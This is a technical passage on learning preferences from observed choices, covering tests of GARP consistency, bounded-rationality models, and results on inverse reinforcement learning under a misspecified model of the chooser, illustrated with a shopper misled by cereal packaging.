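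Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation similar to that in the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households. With ten purchases, over 90% of random records pass GARP once there are nine goods. Even with 50 purchases, 95% pass when there are 20 goods. So a shopper who divides the budget at random among 20 goods will probably have a Houtman–Maks index of 1 after 50 purchases, even though no rule could predict exactly which bundle the shopper will buy each time.

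Stronger assumptions about utility make the test harder to pass. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random records satisfy GARP. If the utility function must be a sum of separate utilities for three groups of eight goods, 66% of random records pass. With six groups of four, only 0.5% do. A narrower class fits fewer random records, which makes a good fit more informative and also makes learning possible.

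Better experimental designs help too, though less. One common design discards budgets too small to cross many others, which lowers the pass rate for 20 goods and 25 choices from 99% to 60%. But an adaptive design, in which each new budget makes the previous bundle exactly affordable, does worse than random budgets, raising the pass rate for ten goods from 77% to 97%.

### What experiments and shopping records show

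*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which each person made 25 choices. For each choice, a computer picked a budget line at random and the person divided tokens between two accounts. The average Afriat index was 0.881. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth.

Chen and colleagues studied the choices of the same 1,055 people in two settings. In an experiment, each person made 22 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Chen and colleagues also obtained records of each person's meat and vegetable purchases from a supermarket chain in southern China and combined them into 24 monthly choices.

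| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| People with no GARP violation | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average Afriat index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People more consistent than their shuffled choices | 77.1% | 22.7% |

For the last row, Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled that person's spending shares among the budgets 10,000 times. A person counts as more consistent than chance if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records have a higher Afriat index than the real one. The average index is almost the same in the two settings, but in the supermarket most people could have got a similar score by chance. They may still not have chosen at random, because a shopper who always spends about the same share on meat scores little higher than a shuffled record, even if those shares are optimal.

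The same caution applies to high scores in other shopping data. Chen and colleagues list average Afriat indices of 0.976 and 0.99 from two earlier supermarket studies, the second by Mark Dean and Daniel Martin.

People's scores in the experiment did not correlate significantly with their scores in the supermarket, whichever index Chen and colleagues used. In a second experiment with 302 people, scores for choices about risk, food and sharing money correlated with one another at 0.25 to 0.41. An estimate of misfit in one setting is therefore a poor guide to misfit in another.

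Consistency is moderately correlated with predictability. In the portfolio experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev analysed, the average Afriat index was 0.870. They used the first 35 of each person's 50 choices to forecast later ones, and scored each forecast by its distance from the actual bundle relative to that bundle's size, with 1 being a perfect score. The correlation between this score and the Afriat index was 0.456. The 20 people who satisfied GARP had an average score of 0.723, compared with 0.688 for everyone else.

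Aguiar and Kashaev made the forecasts with a general time-series model that they had trained further on 50,000 artificial shoppers who all satisfied GARP. This training reduced the distance between forecast and actual bundles by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five to fifteen. Over the next ten choices, it improved the forecasts for 121 of the 154 people. Assuming consistent preferences can therefore improve predictions even for people whose choices are inconsistent.

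### Inconsistency or the wrong formula

When a formula such as CES fits badly, the agent may be inconsistent or the formula may be wrong. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, fit a formula by minimising the conflict between its ranking of bundles and the ranking that the choices reveal. A 2014 version of the paper divides the remaining conflict into inconsistency, which no utility function could remove, and misspecification, the additional conflict that comes from using only that formula.

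The lowest sample error in a utility class is likewise the sum of one minus the Houtman–Maks index, which is the part due to inconsistency, and a remainder due to the class (again counting ties as correct). In the earlier record of six coffee and tea purchases, the best linear function made two mistakes. No increasing utility function explains more than four of those purchases, so the Houtman–Maks index is 4/6 and the whole error is due to inconsistency. The bread and butter shopper's record is perfectly consistent, so the whole error there is due to the linear class.

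With many goods or few purchases, this division attributes too much of the misfit to misspecification. If a random shopper happens to satisfy GARP, the measured inconsistency is zero, so all the misfit of a linear utility function is counted as misspecification.

The fitting method can also matter. Halevy and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recovery Methods*, designed an experiment to compare how well two methods predict choices. One minimises the distance between predicted and actual bundles, and the other minimises the conflict between the utility function's ranking of bundles and the ranking revealed by the choices.

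### Models of imperfect choosers

Another response to inconsistent choices is to use a class of rules that describes how people depart from maximising a single utility function. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, tea over cocoa and cocoa over coffee, but picks coffee when all three are available. No ranking explains more than three of these four choices. Two well-known models explain all of them:

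- **Shortlisting:** The person first rejects some options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. Here the person drops cocoa whenever tea is available, and otherwise prefers cocoa to coffee and coffee to tea.
- **Limited attention:** The person has a fixed ranking but does not notice every option, and removing an unnoticed option does not affect which others the person notices. Here the person likes coffee best but overlooks it when the only alternative is cocoa.

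In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) extend the Houtman–Maks idea to other classes by calculating the fewest mistakes that any version of each model makes on a person's choices. For limited attention with four options, checking every combination of a ranking and a pattern of attention would involve about 630 million cases per person. Akgün and Gerasimou instead use constraint programming, which rules out large groups of cases by logical deduction.

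They applied this to two experiments in which members of an online knitting community chose patterns. In the first, 277 people chose from all 11 possible menus of two or more out of four dresses. In the second, 336 people chose from 16 menus of five ponchos. In the first experiment, 70% of people each made choices that all fit a single ranking, compared with 50% in the second. The table shows how often each model perfectly fits the choices of the remaining people, and how often it fits those of simulated people who choose at random.

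| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting (transitive criteria) | 4.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |

Limited attention fits everyone in the poncho experiment, but it also fits all 10,000 random choosers, so its fit is not evidence for the model. Nobody chose from menus of three ponchos, so the data don't restrict the pattern of attention on those menus. Shortlisting fits far fewer people but hardly ever fits random choices.

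A simple utility class that allows some error can be more informative about a person than a rich class that fits every choice. The ordinary ranking model almost always fits a person's choices with only one or two mistakes, and usually only one ranking achieves the best fit. For 68% of the inconsistent people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment, this fit is better than random choice would be likely to produce.

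### Rejecting a class

A learner may also want to test whether the agent's preferences belong to a given class at all. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, use the PAC model to construct such tests. One of their examples is the class of homothetic preferences, under which doubling the budget doubles the amount of every good. Their method has three steps:

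1. Find a quantity that is zero at all prices for demand functions in the class, but not for any others. For homothetic preferences, this is the second derivative of demand with respect to income.
2. Collect enough purchases that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rational demand function that fits them is within ε of the agent's own.
3. Fit one such function and calculate the quantity. If it is further from zero than an error of ε could explain, reject the class. Otherwise, collect more data and repeat with a smaller ε and δ.

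If the agent belongs to the class, the fitted function is close to one for which the quantity is zero. A large value is then unlikely, so the test wrongly rejects with probability at most δ. Failing to reject does not prove that the agent belongs, though the probability of rejecting an agent outside the class approaches 1 as the record grows.

The test can be much faster than an exact one. Deciding whether a record is consistent with weakly separable preferences, in which goods form groups with their own utilities, is NP-hard. In simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, 60 purchases were enough to reject this class in every setting. For homothetic preferences, 60 were enough in four of the five settings, and 100 were needed in the fifth, where the departures were extremely weak. The conditions were favourable because the fitted demand functions had the same form as the ones that generated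 the data.

The method assumes that the agent exactly maximises some smooth utility function, although an extension allows for errors in measuring the purchases. If the agent sometimes lapses, the lapses may cause a rejection.

We can use prediction errors to test a class while allowing for lapses. The lower bound on η from the Houtman–Maks index works for any class if we replace 1 − HM with the lowest sample error in that class. Suppose the best linear function makes 2,000 mistakes on a record of 10,000 purchases, and an SPLC rule learned from the same record mispredicts 260 of 2,000 new ones. Then η for the linear class is at least 0.188, and by Hoeffding's inequality the SPLC rule's true error is at most 0.157, each with 95% confidence.

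Both bounds hold together with probability at least 90%. When they do, every linear function has an error at least three percentage points higher than the SPLC rule's, so the linear class is too narrow for this agent. The argument does not assume that the agent has any utility function, SPLC or otherwise.

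## Why accurate prediction may not reveal preferences

Suppose a unit of cereal A is worth 2 to a shopper and a unit of cereal B is worth 1, but B's attractive packaging makes it seem worth 3. The shopper's budget never covers a whole unit of either cereal, and the shopper spends it all on the one that seems better value for money. The shopper therefore buys B whenever it costs less than 1.5 times as much as A.

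A linear utility function with weights of 2 on A and 3 on B predicts every purchase, so the best-in-class error η is zero and the purchases satisfy GARP. If prices vary enough, a learner will recover the ratio of 3 to 2 almost exactly. But this function ranks the cereals in the wrong order. At equal prices, the shopper buys B and gets half the value that A would have given for the same money.

Observing more purchases of this kind cannot correct the mistake. A second shopper who is unaffected by packaging and really does value A at 2 and B at 3 would buy the same bundle as the first in every situation, so no algorithm that uses only purchase data can distinguish them. But at equal prices, anyone shopping on their behalf should buy A for the first shopper and B for the second.

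Measuring lost utility does not solve the problem either. Over a long record, recommendations from the method of Sakaue and colleagues lose little more utility per purchase, judged by the shopper's real values, than the shopper's own choices do. But they may lose just as much, because when the shopper mistakenly chooses B, a learner that recommends B makes the same mistake.

### Values and decision procedures

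*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes the agent's biases, turns R into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

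They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. For the cereal shopper, all of these explanations fit every purchase:

| Value of A | Value of B | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Triple the value of B, then buy the best value for money |
| 2 | 3 | Buy the best value for money |
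| −2 | −3 | Buy the worst value for money |
| 0 | 0 | Follow a fixed habit that produces these purchases |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner p and a reward R, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running p on R gives π, so a short addition turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π. But a few extra lines of code also turn a program for π into a program for an absurd pair. One such pair is the fixed habit with zero reward. Another has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

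Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines of code, so we can't use simplicity to tell what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify the strength of each bias in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of human planning would need many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

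The ambiguity can make it unsafe to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, without assumptions about the planner, any action a helper takes will lead to at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour.

### What assumptions and other evidence can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible preference or a mistake, and that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. They do not think this makes the task hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where others go wrong, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

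Suppose the shop sometimes sells cereal B in a plain bag, and the shopper then buys it only when it costs less than half as much as A. The purchases now show that the packaging triples B's apparent value, but they do not show which apparent value is right, since someone buying a gift may care about the box. If we assume that packaging has no effect on how much this shopper enjoys the cereal, the purchases of plain bags reveal that A is truly worth twice as much as B to the shopper. A blind tasting could also reveal this, if we assume that enjoyment at the tasting is what the shopper values.

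Such assumptions can be useful without being exact. *Human irrationality* tested learners that assumed the right type of bias for a simulated person but the wrong strength. In many cases they still inferred the person's goals much better than learners that assumed Boltzmann choice. Similarly, a learner that assumes packaging doubles the apparent value of B will estimate B's value at 1.5, which is too high, but will still correctly rank A first.

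*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some mistakes about which options a person had push the inferred preferences towards the opposite of the true ones. For example, suppose a shopper prefers coffee but buys tea because coffee is always sold out. A learner that assumes coffee was on the shelf will conclude that the shopper prefers tea. It will still predict every purchase correctly as long as coffee stays sold out.

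### Which wrong models still work

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent's utility is usually the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, and a higher γ means a more patient agent. The learner assumes a behavioural model, such as Boltzmann choice, and looks for a reward function that would produce the observed policy under that model.

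*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows when a learner can get the right answer about an agent's preferences despite assuming the wrong model of how the agent chooses. Suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann choice and only needs to know which policies are best for the agent. It will get this right whatever the exact pattern of the agent's mistakes, as long as the agent takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often.

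A learner can be wrong about β and still rank all policies correctly, but only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational. In the earlier example of an 88 to 12 split, assuming β = 2 instead of 1 halves the inferred utility gap, but the same option still has the higher utility.

The cereal shopper does not meet even the weaker condition. At equal prices, A is the best choice, but the shopper chooses B most often. This remains true if we add some random variation to the shopper's choices.

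The standard models are also sensitive to errors in the discount factor, γ. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the functions rank all policies the same way) to 1 (the functions rank them in opposite ways). They prove that any error in the learner's γ, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

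Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is indifferent about taking some action. A learner who assumes γ = 0.98 can explain this with a reward function that gives the action a reward of 980 now and −1,000 one step later, because 0.98 × 1,000 = 980. But with the agent's real discount factor, the later loss counts as 990, so the action loses 10 overall. If everything else at stake is worth about 1, this reward function makes avoiding the action more important than everything else. The same can happen when the two discount factors are closer together, because the rewards can be larger. With γ = 0.99 and an assumed value of 0.989, rewards of 9,890 now and −10,000 one step later also produce an overall loss of 10.

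A similar theorem covers errors about how actions lead to new situations. Both theorems describe the worst case and apply only if the learner considers reward functions like the one above. A learner who could rule these out might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function was not ruled out too. For instance, a wrong discount factor may do no harm if the learner knows that only one transition between situations carries any reward.

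### Small errors in the model

Skalse and Abate found that slight departures from the assumed model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function. This is because the inferred function is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different policies. This condition fails for every model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards, including Boltzmann choice, provided that the set of possible reward functions includes all those of some fixed size.

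The problem arises when agents are close to indifferent. Suppose one person values coffee at 10.004 and tea at 10, while another has these values reversed. With β = 1, the first person picks coffee 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%. A change of 0.2 percentage points in how often someone picks coffee is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

Under Skalse and Abate's measure, this is the largest possible error, because the measure does not depend on the scale of the rewards. If both people really are almost indifferent, they lose very little utility from the mistake. But an unreliable chooser with β = 0.001 and a utility gap of 4 would produce the same 50.1%, and the mistake matters more for that person.

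Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative and a positive result. They measure a model's error by relative entropy. The negative result applies when actions are continuous. For any assumed model and any finite record of choices, they construct an agent that is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but for which the squared error in the learned reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible value.

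In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the record contains one choice. A parameter θ determines whether the agent prefers low or high numbers. The agent follows the Boltzmann model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case it becomes a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is a trillionth wide, it receives only about a thousandth of the probability, so the agent still behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. Suppose the recorded number is 0.9. A learner who assumes the plain Boltzmann model concludes that θ is close to 1, even though anyone who knows about this exception would have overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0.

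Hong and colleagues consider such an agent unlikely in practice, since its oddity has to match the record exactly. Their positive result excludes it with two assumptions. One is that a unique list of reward parameters fits the data best. The other is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. This means roughly that if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

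(2/c) × the average relative entropy between the agent and the model.

If c is 0.5 and the average relative entropy is 0.01, the bound is 0.04, and halving the model's error halves the bound.

If the packaging in the cereal example made B seem only 5% more valuable, a learner who ignored this effect would value B at 1.05 instead of 1. The inferred ranking would be wrong only if the packaging more than doubled B's apparent value.

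Hong and colleagues also simulated agents that were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and trained another policy to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred reward fell as the learner's model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation policy. This is encouraging, but the inference was fairly easy because each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

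Skalse and Abate object to the assumptions behind the positive result, because in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well, and it is unclear how often strong concavity holds. They also criticise using ordinary distance to compare reward functions. A reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

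### Why the prediction guarantee still holds

The agnostic bound err(h) ≤ η + ε limits only how often the learned rule predicts the wrong bundle, so it does not conflict with any of these results. Armstrong and Mindermann start with a learner that already predicts the agent perfectly. Skalse and Abate consider reward functions that reproduce the observed policy exactly under the learner's model. The errors they describe can therefore occur even when the prediction error is zero. The four explanations of the cereal purchases make identical predictions, so choosing between them does not change err(h).

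*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how much a learner can do with accurate prediction alone if the agent's choices follow a particular version of the Boltzmann model. One reward function that always fits is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action, but this is usually not the agent's own reward function. For example, someone might usually buy a coffee machine when they see one, but only for the coffee it will make. The logarithmic reward function treats the purchase itself as rewarding.

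The paper proves that this reward function is still good enough to compare any two policies, as long as the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same. If coffee machines become unreliable, the comparison can go wrong, because the reward for buying one does not depend on whether it works. To recover a reward function that remains valid after such changes, the learner needs extra information, for example that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. If the behavioural model is wrong, the method still produces a single reward function, but it may not be the agent's.

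### When prices change

Even a learner who only wants predictions has to worry about changing circumstances, because η and ε are averages over one distribution of situations.

Suppose a shopper buys coffee when it costs less than 4 and tea otherwise, without ever looking at the price of tea. The budget is 1, tea costs 2, and the price of coffee is equally likely to be anything between 2 and 6. A linear utility function that gives coffee twice the weight of tea predicts coffee whenever it costs less than 4, so it is always right and η is zero. With enough data, the learner will learn a weight ratio very close to 2.

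Then a poor harvest raises the price of tea to 3. The learned function now predicts that the shopper will buy coffee whenever it costs less than 6, which it always does. Because the shopper still switches to tea when coffee reaches 4, the function is wrong half the time. A ratio of 4/3 would predict every purchase at the new prices, but the earlier purchases are strong evidence against it.

| Weight of coffee relative to tea | Error when tea costs 2 | Error when tea costs 3 | Average |
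|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

If the learner had seen both tea prices equally often, the problem would have been visible in the data, because every linear function would have been wrong in at least one sixth of situations.

When the mix of situations changes, a prediction rule's error grows by at most a factor of k, provided the agent still behaves the same way in each situation and no situation becomes more than k times as common. If k is 5, a rule that was wrong 2% of the time will be wrong at most 10% of the time. In the example, tea had never cost 3 before, so no such k exists.

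Predictions can also fail when prices stay the same. If the shop starts selling cereal B only in plain bags, the learned function still predicts that the shopper will buy B whenever it costs less than 1.5 times as much as A. But the shopper now buys B only when it costs less than half as much as A, so the prediction is wrong whenever B costs between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much as A. Someone who knew the shopper's real values and the effect of the packaging would have predicted the change.

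A common reason for inferring rewards is to use them in a new environment. As Hong and colleagues note, if we knew that the environment would stay the same, we could simply copy the agent's behaviour. However, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for the standard behavioural models, watching an agent in one environment cannot guarantee a reward function that works in all others, even if the learner's model of the agent is exactly right.

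### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

One remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner can choose among environments that have the same rewards but differ in the effects of actions. It tries each environment in turn, then requests demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most about the rewards. In all the available environments, the loss from acting on the inferred rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, there can also be an error that more demonstrations don't reduce, because none of the available environments reveals some parts of the reward function.

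Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes. A version that actively chose mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active version often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. If the agent wanders evenly around such a maze, the learner can conclude that all the squares the agent can reach are equally valuable.

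The method assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the agent follows a version of Boltzmann choice with a known β. If the agent departs from this model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the optimum. For the cereal shopper this error would be large, and watching the shopper at other prices would not remove it, because B has the same packaging at every price.

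Another approach is to imitate the agent without trying to find out what it values. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners that cannot copy an expert exactly, such as a robot that lacks a person's sense of touch. They measure the misfit by comparing how often the expert and the learner's closest policy take each action in each state. If the learner has finitely many policies and knows the effects of actions, it can find one whose total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

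3/(1 − γ) × misfit + a sampling error,

where the sampling error shrinks like 1/√N for N recorded actions. This resembles η + ε, except that the misfit counts 30 times over when γ is 0.9. The bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, so the learner does not need to know which one is the expert's. But it only promises to do nearly as well as the expert. A perfect imitator of the cereal shopper also buys B.

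Misfit is so harmful partly because a learner's mistakes change the situations it will face. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps in a task of 100 steps. On average, it is off course for one step if it can always recover immediately, but for about 37 if it can never recover.

To avoid such errors, the learner has to practise. Earlier methods save time by starting each practice run from a state that the expert visited, but the learner may be unable to reach some of these states. For example, a robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to include starting states that the learner's own best policy would visit.

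In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use additional evidence to infer values. They train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples from tasks where the rewards are known. The network does not need a model of people's biases. With enough data, its predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows, provided that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards well even from very poor demonstrations.

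For cereals, the training examples could pair people's purchases with their ratings in blind tastings. If everyone in the data is equally susceptible to packaging, the network learns to correct for it. But suppose that, among people who buy as if A were worth 2 and B were worth 3, half really value B at 3 and the packaging misleads the other half, who value it at 1. The prediction of B's value with the lowest expected squared error is then 2, which is wrong for everyone. The method also assumes that tastings measure value better than purchases do, which is a normative judgment.

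People sometimes correct their own mistakes. If the shopper notices at breakfast that cereal B is disappointing, the packaging may gradually lose its effect, and later purchases will be better evidence of the shopper's preferences than earlier ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results on people who are still discovering their tastes may then apply. For a single repeated decision, a learner who always predicts that the latest choice is the best one has a bound on total loss only 1 higher than the person's own.

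If the choices approach a Boltzmann pattern, the learner also needs to know β to work out how strong the person's preferences are. Suppose β is 1, the rewards sum to zero, and the person's choices among three options settle at 50%, 30% and 20%. The rewards are then about 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. Neither result applies if the packaging never stops misleading the cereal shopper. The most recent purchase at equal prices is still B, and the same calculation gives only the apparent values of the cereals.
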